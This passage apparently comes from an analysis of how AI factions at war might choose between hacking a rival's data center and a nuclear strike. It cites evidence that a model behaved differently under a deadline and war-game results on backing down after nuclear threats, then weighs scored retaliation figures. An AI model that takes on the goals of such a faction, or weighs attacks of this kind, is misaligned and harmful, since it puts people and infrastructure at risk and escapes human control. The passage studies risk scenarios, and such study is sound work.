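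Restraint in a test without a deadline is also weak evidence, because GPT-5.2 behaved so differently under one. An AI faction at war would have its own goals, and its own computers would be at risk. None of these studies put a model in that position or let it choose between hacking a rival's data center and destroying it.

In Payne's games, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. This is only rough evidence, but if AI factions responded similarly, the worked example's 30 points for retaliation would be too low for a nuclear strike. If the retaliation figure were above 55, the cyberattack would be the better choice even for a faction that wants only to destroy.
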